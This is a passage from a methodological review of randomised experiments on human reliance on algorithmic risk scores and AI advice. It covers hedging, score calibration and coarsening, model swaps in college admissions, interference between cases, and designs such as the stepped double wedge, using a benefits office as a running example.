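A case-by-case count could still record over-reliance here, but it would mostly show that staff believed their employer. It would measure their judgement only if they could have noticed that the scores were uninformative, for example through feedback on earlier decisions or a warning that some scores might be wrong. The office can also randomise who gets this information. If half of the caseworkers learn the correct answer after each claim and the effect among them falls from 12 points to 4 by the end of the test, they have learned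 to discount the scores. If it stays at 12, they are still relying on scores that they could have found to be useless.

#### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in effect shuffled an AI's stated confidence, using words instead of numbers. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model, which answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. In two of these groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge.

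| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half of the AI answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half of the AI answers hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges. They raised accuracy even though their placement did not indicate which answers were wrong. One reason is that the AI was wrong half the time, so people lost little by trusting it less. Hedges also prompted people to check the answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

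The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions it got right. If the AI had been right on 90% of questions, the same changes would have reduced overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives a loss of about 9 points. Kim and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain.

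Seeing hedges on some answers may also have changed how people responded to answers without them. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. If hedges make people warier in general, comparing how the same person responds to hedged and unhedged answers understates the effect of hedging.

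#### A scoring fault at a child-welfare hotline

A fault in a working system sometimes changes scores that an experimenter would not be allowed to change. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a child-welfare hotline that sometimes displayed incorrect risk scores. Workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Presumably they noticed that the score did not fit the report.

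However, a fault does not affect cases at random. If it mostly affected families with incomplete records, workers might have departed from the recommendation for those families even without the fault. An agency can reduce this problem by recalculating the correct scores and comparing cases with the same correct score but different displayed scores.

### Shifting the score by a random amount

A random shift keeps most of the score's information. On closed claims, the office could add 10 points to half of the scores, subtract 10 from the rest, and fit the equation

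chance of refusal = a + b × algorithm's own score + c × shift.

The coefficient b combines the influence of the score with everything else that makes high-scoring claims look suspicious. The shift is random, so c is the effect of one extra displayed point. If caseworkers refuse 40% of claims after an upward shift and 36% after a downward one, c is 4 percentage points divided by the 20-point difference in displayed score, or 0.2 percentage points per displayed point.

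This average can understate a strong response. If a caseworker refuses every claim with a displayed score above 50%, altering the score will change decisions only on claims that the algorithm scores between about 40% and 60%. The office should therefore estimate c separately for claims near the middle of the scale.

Shifting the score on a live claim by even 10 points means showing a number that the office knows is wrong. Swapping between two models avoids this.

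### Swapping models in college admissions

Lee and colleagues tested a swap at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. A model trained on the university's past decisions predicted each applicant's chance of admission, and the score was the decile of that prediction, with 10 the highest. Fewer applicants were submitting standardised test scores, and the university wanted the new score to help officers decide which applications needed attention. The university did not automatically admit or reject anyone based on the score.

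The researchers trained two models by the same method on the same kinds of information, one using a single year of applications and the other using two. Given a pair of applicants from an earlier round, one admitted and one rejected, the one-year model ranked the admitted applicant higher about 81% of the time and the two-year model about 82%. Yet the models placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who did not know which model it came from.

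#### The estimator

The one-year and two-year models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, and each gave the higher score to about half of them. Even a strong response to the score would cancel out in a comparison of everyone who had the one-year model's score with everyone who had the two-year model's, so Lee and colleagues divided these applicants by which model scored them higher.

Let S1 be the one-year model's score, S2 the two-year model's score, and p the share of these applicants for whom S1 is higher. Then

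effect of the higher score = p × (admission rate when S1 is shown − admission rate when S2 is shown, for applicants with S1 > S2) + (1 − p) × (admission rate when S2 is shown − admission rate when S1 is shown, for applicants with S2 > S1).

This estimates the average of D(H) − D(L), where D is 1 if the university admits the applicant, and H and L are the higher and lower of the two scores. We can calculate it without knowing the correct decision, so it is useful in admissions, where people can reasonably disagree about who deserves a place.

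| Applicants | Number | Admitted when the higher score was shown | Admitted when the lower score was shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Two-year model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| All whose scores differed | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 (0.33) |

Admission rates rose steeply with the displayed score, but this would also happen if the officers never looked at the scores. The models were trained to predict admission, so they should give high scores to applicants who will get in anyway. The rise therefore does not by itself establish Lee and colleagues' claim that the scores were "consequential inputs" to decisions. The randomised comparison removes this confounding and gives an effect of 0.42 points.

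#### How much the null result rules out

The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were "largely invariant" to which score the officers saw, and that the data rule out effects larger than roughly one point. But one point is large relative to the 4.0% of applicants admitted when officers saw the lower score. Against that baseline, the estimate is a rise of 11%, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 27%. The trial rules out officers simply following the score, but the choice of model could still raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

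Most of the changes in score were also small. About 45% of these applicants had scores only one decile apart, and the average gap was about two deciles. Lee and colleagues report the effect for each size of gap, but their table reverses the sign for applicants who got the higher score from the one-year model. The admission rates in the same table give these corrected figures when both groups are combined:

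| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score (points) | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | +2.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 deciles | 1,156 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 deciles | 462 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 deciles | 164 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

If officers were following the score, the effect should grow with the gap. It grows up to three deciles, then is close to zero at four and strongly negative at five. The average effect across gaps of two to six deciles is about 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.4. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for that result if the comparison had been planned in advance, but it was not, and it is easy to find a pattern by grouping results after seeing them. These figures are a good reason to repeat the trial with larger gaps, but they do not establish that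 the score influenced officers.

Lee and colleagues also looked at the 3,561 applicants to whom the two models gave different scores, at least one of them a 9 or 10. These applicants had a better chance of admission, so an effect should be easier to find. With the signs corrected, the estimate is about +0.5 points with a standard error of about 1, which is too imprecise to show whether there was an effect.

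Even a true effect of zero could mean either that officers gave the score little weight or that they used it but sensibly ignored small differences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. An arm with no score would have helped, because a change in admissions when the score was hidden would show that officers were using it. Recording reading times would also have helped, since the score was meant to guide officers' attention and might have done so without changing who got in.

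#### The ethical argument and its limit

Lee and colleagues consider it unethical to show officers a deliberately less favourable score for some applicants. They argue that the swap was acceptable because neither model was clearly better, so no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse. Officers also reviewed every application and made every final decision.

The two-year model did slightly better in both of the researchers' accuracy tests, though. They reply that its older data might have made it less accurate in the new cycle. That is reasonable, but it means the case for treating the models as equals rested partly on a guess about the future.

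Models with similar overall accuracy can also score some groups differently. The two-year model scored applicants from under-represented minorities, and those who were the first in their family to attend university, about half a decile higher on average than the one-year model did. For these applicants, randomising the model therefore also tested the effect of a higher score. The effect was not significant in either group, but for minority applicants the interval runs from about −0.9 to 4.0 points, so a substantial effect remains possible.

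Lee and colleagues concede that applicants shown the lower of the two scores "bore a real consequence of the design". Their argument justifies swapping only between scores that an organisation would be willing to use for everyone. It does not justify shuffling, shifting or exaggerating scores on live cases, because the experimenter then knows that the displayed number is worse than the one it replaces. A benefits office that retrains its algorithm could swap the old and new scores if it does not yet know whether the new version is better.

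### Overconfident and underconfident scores

An experimenter can make a calibrated score overconfident by pushing it towards 0% or 100%, and underconfident by pushing it towards 50%. One way to do this is

log odds displayed = k × log odds of the calibrated score.

With k = 2, a score of 70% becomes 84% and a score of 30% becomes 16%. With k = 0.5, the same two scores become 60% and 40%.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's stated confidence in its recommendations. They asked 126 people to identify the city in each photograph from three options. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every arm, and only its average stated confidence differed.

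| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Participants adopted more advice when the AI expressed more confidence, but they improved most when its confidence matched its accuracy. By the researchers' measures, an overconfident AI raised misuse (adopting wrong advice) from 28% with the well-calibrated AI to 41%, and an underconfident AI raised disuse (rejecting right advice) from 73% to 83%. Participants still did better with either miscalibrated AI than in their first answers.

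Participants could describe their AI as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI answered correctly, while random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. It would be unfair to blame the misuse on carelessness, since most participants didn't recognise the problem.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after each practice task. This time, about three-quarters recognised the problem, and they followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often. But they also rejected its right advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They had lowered their opinion of the AI's accuracy as well as its confidence, although it was still 70% accurate.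 The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each one, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect of calibration. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles before and after seeing advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on half the puzzles. They called the confidence calibrated when it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated in the reverse cases. Advice raised accuracy by 20 points on puzzles with calibrated confidence and by only 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated confidence.

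However, every participant saw the same advice and the same confidence label on a given puzzle. The 20 and the 2 therefore come from different puzzles, and part of the gap could be due to how hard the puzzles were or how often the advice was right. To isolate the effect of confidence, the researchers could have kept the puzzle and advice the same and randomly varied whether each person saw high or low confidence. In an earlier pilot, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles, which had five options each, so participants probably had few right answers that bad advice could change.

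Fregosi and colleagues cite research by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes became more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This could happen if people give the AI's advice too little weight, as the radiologists did with its readings of chest X-rays. An exaggerated score would then lead them to give the advice closer to the right weight. But staff who discover the exaggeration may discount every later score, and an office that displays inflated risks on live claims is misinforming its caseworkers.

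### Coarsening the score into bands

Coarsening the score can correct some of the same mistakes without stating anything false. Suppose a loan officer should approve any applicant with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but requires 65%. The officer will wrongly reject an applicant with a score of 55%. If the screen shows only "above 50%", that applicant looks the same as others with scores of 75% or 95%, and the officer is more likely to approve the loan.

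*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this idea with 149 American loan specialists. Each judged 50 past applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. A decision was correct if the specialist approved an applicant who had repaid on time or rejected one who had not.

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No score | 67.8% |
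| Full score, from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The cutoff at 50 beat the full score by 4.0 points (standard error 1.7), and specialists decided about 7% faster with it. The other cutoffs showed no clear benefit. With a cutoff of 70, for example, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying appears as "below 70", which suggests rejection even though approval is the better choice. Dreyfuss and Hoong chose 50 in advance because the two kinds of error cost participants the same. If wrongly approving a loan cost more than wrongly rejecting one, the best cutoff would be higher.

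The AI had seen everything in the application that the specialists saw, so they had no extra information to add. Following the score exactly would have made 82% of decisions correct, and the cutoff at 50 probably helped by making the score work more like a recommendation. In the benefits office, where a caseworker may have spoken to the claimant, a single cutoff could hide the difference between a score of 51% and one of 99%. The caseworker should be more willing to accept a good explanation from the claimant over a score of 51%.

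Coarsening the AI's score made little difference to accuracy in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants judged whether statements were true and could look them up online. They were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's estimate for each statement, 72.3% with its full probability, and 72.5% when the display reduced that probability to one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%). Each value was the average for its band, so the coarse scores were still calibrated. Coarsening evidently does not always produce the gain seen with the loan specialists.

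### Effort as an outcome

A displayed score can change how hard people work on a case as well as what they decide. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, 1,501 participants saw the AI's full probability for each of 30 statements. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance.

The AI may have been more confident about easier statements, which people would have checked quickly anyway. The experiment's second stage provides some support for this, since people who could not see the AI's probabilities were more often right on the statements it was confident about. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that showing accurate AI probabilities reduces effort, with little effect on the quality of what people find out for themselves.

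The fact-checkers spent less time, but they did not always defer to the AI. When its probability was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have been right more often had they copied its answer. A short decision time is therefore poor evidence of over-reliance.

To measure directly how confidence affects effort, an office could randomly display a score of 70% or 95% on the same closed claim and record how long caseworkers spend on it and which documents they open. If the higher score halves the time they spend, the office might miss this by looking only at their decisions, especially if most of the claims in the test are easy enough to decide correctly at a glance.

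## Randomising by case, by person or by site

When software randomises claims, each caseworker sees recommendations on some claims and not on others. Caseworkers learn from the recommendations they see, so a recommendation on one claim may change their decisions on others, an effect called interference.

A caseworker who sees recommendations on half of their claims may notice that the algorithm tends to recommend refusing claimants with irregular pay, and start refusing such claimants in the other half too. The gap between the arms then shrinks, even though the algorithm has influenced decisions in both. The caseworker may also come to trust the algorithm and follow it more each week. Or they may ignore it because they want to treat all claimants alike and only half of the claims come with advice. In each case, the test shows how people behave with advice on half of their claims, while the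 office usually wants to know what would happen with advice on all of them.

### Three models of how people adapt

Raji and Liu give three models of the probability that someone follows a recommendation that differs from their own view. In each one, the probability starts at some level s and changes with what the person has seen so far:

- exposure: s + a × share of earlier cases with a recommendation
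- limited capacity: s − a × share of earlier cases with a high-risk recommendation
- low trust: s − a × share of earlier cases with a wrong recommendation.

The number a is the strength of the adaptation. The exposure model assumes that people like to work consistently, and so make more use of information that is nearly always available. The capacity model describes staff who can act on only a limited number of warnings. The low-trust model describes people who discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This model applies only where people learn the right answer before the next case, which a bail judge often cannot do.

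The table applies the models to the benefits office, assuming that a is 0.4, a quarter of recommendations are to refuse, and 10% are wrong.

| Model | Starting level | Followed with advice on half of claims | Followed with advice on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Limited capacity | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Low trust | 70% | 68% | 66% |

A test that shows the recommendation on a random half of claims would therefore underestimate the effect of a full rollout if exposure matters most, and overestimate it under either of the other models. More than one of these processes may operate at once, so an analyst can't be sure which way to adjust the estimate.

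Raji and Liu compare two ways of assigning the same number of recommendations to two identical judges. In the first, each judge sees the recommendation in half of their cases. In the second, one judge sees it in every case and the other never does. Under the exposure model, the second arrangement gives a larger estimated effect on decisions, by

a × (average difference between the recommended decision and the judge's own) / 2.

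If the algorithm would grant 6 percentage points more claims than caseworkers would alone, the first arrangement gives an estimated increase of 3 points and the second gives 4.2. Real judges differ, so a trial of the second kind needs many of them, or the differences between them will hide the effect of the advice.

### What the Dane County data show about interference

In the Dane County trial, one judge saw the risk assessment in about half of the cases. Raji and Liu used the data to simulate what might have happened with two or three judges. They kept the real defendants and recommendations, divided the cases among the imaginary judges, and used the models above to generate new decisions. Under the exposure model, the estimate changed most when one of two judges had all the cases with an assessment and the other had none. Changing who saw the assessment changed the estimated effect on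 decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but had little influence on the estimate for white men.

These results show how much the choice of unit could matter if the exposure model were true, but they are not evidence that the real judge adapted. The simulation treats the judge's actual decisions as the ones the judge would have made without the assessment, even where the judge had read it. A tenfold change may also be small in percentage points if the original effect was close to zero. The estimated effect on whether decisions were correct usually changed about a tenth as much as the effect on the decisions themselves.

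The simulations of the other two models add little. Low accuracy led to an underestimate of the assessment's effect, as the low-trust model implies. For limited capacity, the paper's main text reports a smaller effect when the algorithm recommends detention more often, but its appendix reports a larger one.

#### The test that found no spillover

Imai and colleagues had looked for interference in the real data. The judge decided the 1,891 cases on 274 dates. Because the researchers did not know the order of cases within a day, they tested whether decisions depended on the share of cases with an assessment on the previous hearing date, after accounting for whether the current case had one. They used a permutation test, which compares the real data with many random reassignments, to judge whether any link was larger than chance would produce. They found no statistically significant evidence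 of spillover.

Raji and Liu object that this test can't detect the interference in their models, where people respond to the overall share of cases in which they have seen the algorithm's output. When a coin toss decides whether to show the output in each case, that share soon settles near 50%. After 100 cases it will usually lie between 40% and 60%, and after 1,000 between 47% and 53%. A judge who follows half of the differing recommendations because they appear in half of the cases will do so on every date, so reshuffling the dates changes nothing. The test could detect a judge's reaction to the previous day's cases, but not a settled habit. Wang and Baiocchi report that Imai and colleagues also acknowledge that the test may have had too little data to detect spillover.

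Raji and Liu also examined the judge's real decisions day by day. On days when more of the cases had an assessment, the judge agreed with it more often in those cases (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in the others (−0.18). They report a similar correlation for the next day (0.24). They describe this as far from conclusive, and the calculation may be flawed. Average daily agreement was 70.1% in cases with an assessment and 65.9% in cases without, but the rates across all cases were 75.5% and 69.9%. If the calculation counted days without any cases of one kind as days of zero agreement, this would lower both averages and could create both same-day correlations, though it would less easily explain the next-day correlation.

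The trial therefore leaves the question open. With one judge and one share of cases, there is nobody to compare the judge with.

### Four effects of repeated advice

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that together describe how advice works on people who receive it repeatedly. Let V(earlier, now) be the share of right decisions at a given point in the trial. The first number is 1 if the person saw the recommendation on every earlier case and 0 if they never did. The second is 1 if they see it on the present case and 0 if they don't. Suppose that after two months the benefits office would have these results:

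| | Earlier claims | Present claim | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(0,0) | Hidden | Hidden | 80% |
| V(0,1) | Hidden | Shown | 84% |
| V(1,1) | Shown | Shown | 82% |
| V(1,0) | Shown | Hidden | 77% |

The four effects are

- global effect = V(1,1) − V(0,0) = +2 points
- immediate effect = V(0,1) − V(0,0) = +4 points
- habituation effect = V(1,1) − V(0,1) = −2 points
- skilling effect = V(1,0) − V(0,0) = −3 points.

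The global effect compares an office that always uses the algorithm with one that never does, which is usually what a manager wants to know. The immediate effect is what happens when someone sees a recommendation for the first time. Habituation is the further change that comes from having seen recommendations before. Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels V(0,1) and leaves the global effect:

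[V(0,1) − V(0,0)] + [V(1,1) − V(0,1)] = V(1,1) − V(0,0).

#### Reading the signs

In this example the recommendation helps at first, then part of the benefit wears off. Caseworkers may have begun to accept recommendations without checking them, or grown tired of them and stopped reading them. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. The office can also check its logs, because accepting recommendations unchecked raises agreement with wrong ones, while ignoring them lowers agreement with right ones. Possible remedies include refresher training and showing recommendations only on claims where they are likely to help.

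Suppose instead that accuracy falls from 80% to 78% when caseworkers first see recommendations, but is 84% among those who have used them for two months. The immediate effect is −2 points, habituation is +6 and the global effect is +4, so a one-day pilot would have led the office to reject a useful tool. The staff evidently need time to learn how to use it. The office could let them practise on closed claims before they use it on live ones, or make the display easier to understand.

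#### Loss of skill

The skilling effect measures how past use of the advice changes people's performance without it. An effect of −3 points means that caseworkers who have relied on the algorithm for two months do worse without it than colleagues who never had it. This matters if the software fails or the office ends its contract. A positive effect would mean that staff had learned something from the recommendations that they could use on their own. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence on whether AI assistance causes a loss of skill as at an early stage, and regard how to measure it rigorously as an open question.

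Loss of skill can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose the office randomises claims, and caseworkers adapt in proportion to the share of claims on which they see advice. With advice on half of the claims, accuracy would be about 83% where the recommendation appears (midway between 84% and 82%) and 78.5% where it does not (midway between 80% and 77%). The measured benefit would be 4.5 points, more than twice the true global effect of 2 points, partly because the algorithm has made caseworkers worse on the claims in the control arm.

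### How far case-level randomisation can miss

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for a simpler process in which people follow the algorithm more as they see more of it, and lose no skill. Their formula assumes that people are equally likely to agree with right and wrong recommendations. This does not hold at the benefits office, where caseworkers working alone agree with 80% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones. It would hold at an insurer whose claims staff, working alone, agreed with 70% of right recommendations and 70% of wrong ones.

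The algorithm's accuracy, m, is 0.9 here. When a member of staff agrees with the algorithm, the chance of a right decision is m, and when they disagree it is 1 − m. Each switch from disagreement to agreement therefore raises the chance of a right decision by m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1 = 0.8.

Showing the recommendation raises agreement at once by i = 0.05. The carry-over, b = 0.2, is the further rise once people have seen recommendations on all earlier claims for a long time. If they have seen them on only a share p of those claims, the further rise is p × b. With recommendations on a random half of claims, p is 0.5, and

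- long-run effect of showing every recommendation = (2m − 1)(i + b) = 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 points
- case-level estimate = (2m − 1)(i + pb) = 0.8 × 0.15 = 12 points
- bias = −(1 − p)(2m − 1)b = −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −8 points.

Staff decide 66% of claims correctly without advice. They would decide 86% correctly if they had advice on every claim, but in a test that gives advice on only half the claims, they would decide 78% of the advised claims correctly. Testing more claims would not remove this 8-point gap, because it comes from how people adapt, not from chance.

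Showing the recommendation on 90% of claims would raise the estimate to 18.4 points, but the hidden arm would be small, so the standard error would rise by about two-thirds for the same total number of claims. A short test does not avoid the problem either, because the effect on the first claim, before anyone has adapted, is only 4 points whichever way the insurer randomises.

Wang and Baiocchi give similar formulas for two other kinds of adaptation. In one, people follow the algorithm less after seeing its mistakes, much as in the low-trust model. In the other, they gradually learn to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The table uses the same values as before, except that b is −0.2 for people who lose trust.

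| How staff adapt | Long-run effect | Case-level estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow more with exposure | 20 points | 12 points |
| Follow less after seeing mistakes | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Learn to tell right from wrong | 24 points | 14 points |

When staff lose trust after seeing the algorithm make mistakes, the error is small, because an algorithm that is right 90% of the time makes few of them. In the other two cases, the test underestimates the benefit by at least two-fifths.

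An analyst who knows both the immediate and the long-run effects can also learn how people have changed. Among the insurer's staff who adapt through exposure alone, seeing recommendations immediately raises accuracy by 4 points and agreement by 5, and the long-run increases are 20 and 25 points. The ratio of accuracy gained to agreement gained is 0.8 in both cases, so staff have begun to follow more recommendations but have not become better at choosing which ones to follow. A rising ratio would suggest that their choices had improved. This interpretation assumes that seeing a recommendation never leads anyone to decide against it when they would otherwise have agreed with it.

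### Randomising people

The simplest solution is to show some people the recommendation on every case and others on none. In the benefits office, 20 caseworkers would always see it and 20 never would. Each group then works as it would under one of the two policies the office is comparing, so the difference between the groups estimates the global effect without the bias above. The estimate is less precise, however, because caseworkers differ in skill, and 8,000 claims decided by 40 people therefore provide less information than 8,000 independent decisions would.

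This design doesn't separate the immediate effect from habituation. If the gap between the groups grows from 4 points in the first week to 10 in the eighth, the caseworkers with recommendations may have learned to use them better. Or new benefit rules may have made claims harder, so that recommendations would now help even caseworkers seeing one for the first time. To tell which, the office needs some caseworkers who see their first recommendation in week eight.

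#### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that includes such people. Some decision-makers always have the recommendation and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. A standard stepped wedge trial has only the staggered starts, and this design adds the staggered stops as a second wedge.

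The grid shows a four-week version for the 40 caseworkers. The group sizes follow Wang and Baiocchi's formula, rounded to whole people. The formula minimises the largest possible error across the four effects combined.

| Group | Caseworkers | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 6 | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Never | 7 | – | – | – | – |
| Start in week 2 | 5 | – | Shown | Shown | Shown |
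| Start in week 3 | 5 | – | – | Shown | Shown |
| Start in week 4 | 6 | – | – | – | Shown |
| Stop in week 2 | 3 | Shown | – | – | – |
| Stop in week 3 | 4 | Shown | Shown | – | – |
| Stop in week 4 | 4 | Shown | Shown | Shown | – |

In week 3, ten caseworkers have seen recommendations throughout (the "always" group and those who stop in week 4), and 13 have never seen one (the "never" group and those who start in week 4). Comparing accuracy between groups gives each effect:

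- global: the ten who have always had it against the 13 who never have
- immediate: the five who start in week 3 against the 13
- habituation: the ten against the five who start in week 3
- skilling: the four who stop in week 3 against the 13.

Wang and Baiocchi assume one decision per person in each period. If each period contains a week of claims, the "immediate" effect becomes the effect over the first week, when caseworkers may already have started to adapt. Shorter periods would reduce this problem but would divide the caseworkers into more groups.

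To run the design, the software stores each staff member's schedule under their staff number and tracks their place in it. This takes more work than the usual method in hospitals, where a patient's record can hold the assignment.

#### What the design costs

One of the groups used to estimate the skilling effect in week 3 has only four caseworkers, and by week 4 only 13 of the 40 caseworkers still contribute to the estimate of the global effect. Splitting the 40 into one group that always sees the advice and one that never does would use all of them every week. This simpler design is therefore better for an office that only wants to know the global effect.

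Case-level randomisation is also more precise than the double wedge, because each person provides decisions both with and without advice. Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to compare the two designs' total error, which combines bias and random error, in estimating the global effect. The table gives the approximate number of decision-makers above which the double wedge did better.

| Size of carry-over | Follow more with exposure | Follow less after seeing mistakes | Learn to tell right from wrong |
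|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,678 | Never did better | 1,247 |
| 0.1 | 833 | Never did better | 260 |
| 0.2 | 175 | 5,827 | Always did better |

"Never" and "always" apply only to the numbers of people simulated. The double wedge needs many people because a larger trial reduces its random error but not the bias of the case-level estimate. If carry-over is weak, that bias is so small that it matters only in a trial huge enough to measure the effect very precisely.

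These thresholds come from simulations in which each person makes one decision per period, so they would differ for caseworkers who decide 50 claims a week. They also concern only the global effect. Case-level randomisation offers no straightforward way to estimate the other three effects without assuming a particular model of how people adapt, so an office worried about loss of skill may prefer the double wedge even when that design estimates the global effect less precisely.

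### Crossover with a break

In a crossover trial, each person works for one period with the advice and one without, in random order. Each person's results with the advice are compared with their own results without it, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out, and a small group can be enough to estimate the effect of the advice fairly precisely.

The weakness is that half of the participants spend the second period working without advice they have just had. Suppose caseworkers' accuracy is 80% without advice and 84% with it, but falls to 77% among those who have just lost it. The advice then appears to add 4 points for those who start without it and 7 points (84% minus 77%) for those who start with it. The average is 5.5 points, although the true benefit is 4.

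A break between the periods can reduce this error, but only if people return to their old way of working. Two weeks may be long enough for a radiologist to forget a particular X-ray, as in the experiment with 227 radiologists, but a habit formed over months could easily last longer. Knowledge of the algorithm may never fade. The analyst can check for carry-over by comparing the two groups in the first period alone, before anyone has switched. This comparison is free of carry-over, but it loses the precision that was the reason for choosing a crossover.

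A crossover with a break therefore suits an experiment on closed cases, where each person uses the tool for a few hours. It is less suitable for measuring the effects of months of daily use, because a break is least likely to remove habits formed over that long.

### Randomising the share of cases

The experimenter can also randomise in two steps. The first step randomly sets the share of each decision-maker's cases that will come with advice. The software then randomly picks which cases those are. Economists use this method when one person's treatment may affect others. In trials of help for job seekers, for example, researchers have varied the share of people who receive help in each local labour market. Raji and Liu suggest treating each decision-maker the way these trials treat a labour market, and note that few experiments on algorithmic advice have done so yet.

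The insurer could randomly assign a third of its staff to see no recommendations, a third to see them on half of their claims and a third to see them on all. If staff follow the algorithm more with exposure, as before, agreement would eventually look like this:

| Share of claims with a recommendation | Agreement where hidden | Agreement where shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | No such claims |
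| Half | 70% | 85% |
| All | No such claims | 95% |

The claims behind the 85% and 95% figures look the same on the screen. The only difference is how often staff have seen recommendations on other claims, so the gap is direct evidence of interference. The Dane County trial could not make this comparison because it had only one judge. Agreement on claims where the recommendation is hidden provides a second check. If it were 75% among staff who see half of the recommendations, they would probably have learned the algorithm's patterns and begun to apply them unaided.

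Comparing staff who see no recommendations with staff who see all of them also estimates the global effect, as in a trial that randomises people. The estimate is less precise because a third of the staff are in the middle group. However, a small gap between the 50% and 100% groups would justify randomising by claim in the insurer's future tests, and randomising by claim needs far fewer people. Unlike the double wedge, this design does not measure loss of skill after long use, because nobody goes from seeing every recommendation to seeing none.

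### Randomising whole sites

All the designs so far assume that the advice shown to one person does not affect another person's decisions. This may fail in an open-plan office, where caseworkers may tell colleagues that the algorithm is useless or pass on a rule they have learned from it. The control group is then partly exposed to the treatment.

People can also affect one another without talking. Suppose an algorithm leads some doctors in a hospital to send more patients to intensive care, where there are few beds. The other doctors' patients may then have to wait for a bed. If their health suffers, the algorithm looks better by comparison, though it may only have changed who got the beds.

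Assigning whole sites to an arm keeps such effects within the site. Raji and Liu cite a 59-hospital trial of prompts that help doctors choose antibiotics for pneumonia. Randomising by site also suits people who decide together, as the child protection teams did, because nobody can show a score to only one person in a meeting.

The drawback is that there are usually few sites. If the benefits agency has six offices, three in each arm, one office with unusually difficult claimants can distort the result, however many claims the offices decide. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that whole sites could follow the schedules of the double wedge, but the four-week grid above has eight schedules, so it needs at least eight sites even with only one on each schedule. An agency with few offices might do better to randomise caseworkers and ask them not to discuss the recommendations, accepting that some will.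 If colleagues mainly copy what the algorithm recommends, these discussions will make the estimated effect too small.

### How existing trials handle adaptation

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once. Only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lingered after people lost access to it.

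| Unit of randomisation | Trials | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 189 | 124 with separate groups, 65 crossover |
| Case | 52 | 46 mixing cases with and without advice, 6 alternating in blocks |
| Group of decision-makers | 11 | 8 with separate groups, 2 stepped wedge, 1 crossover |
| None (everyone decided before and after advice) | 21 | – |
| Not stated | 1 | – |

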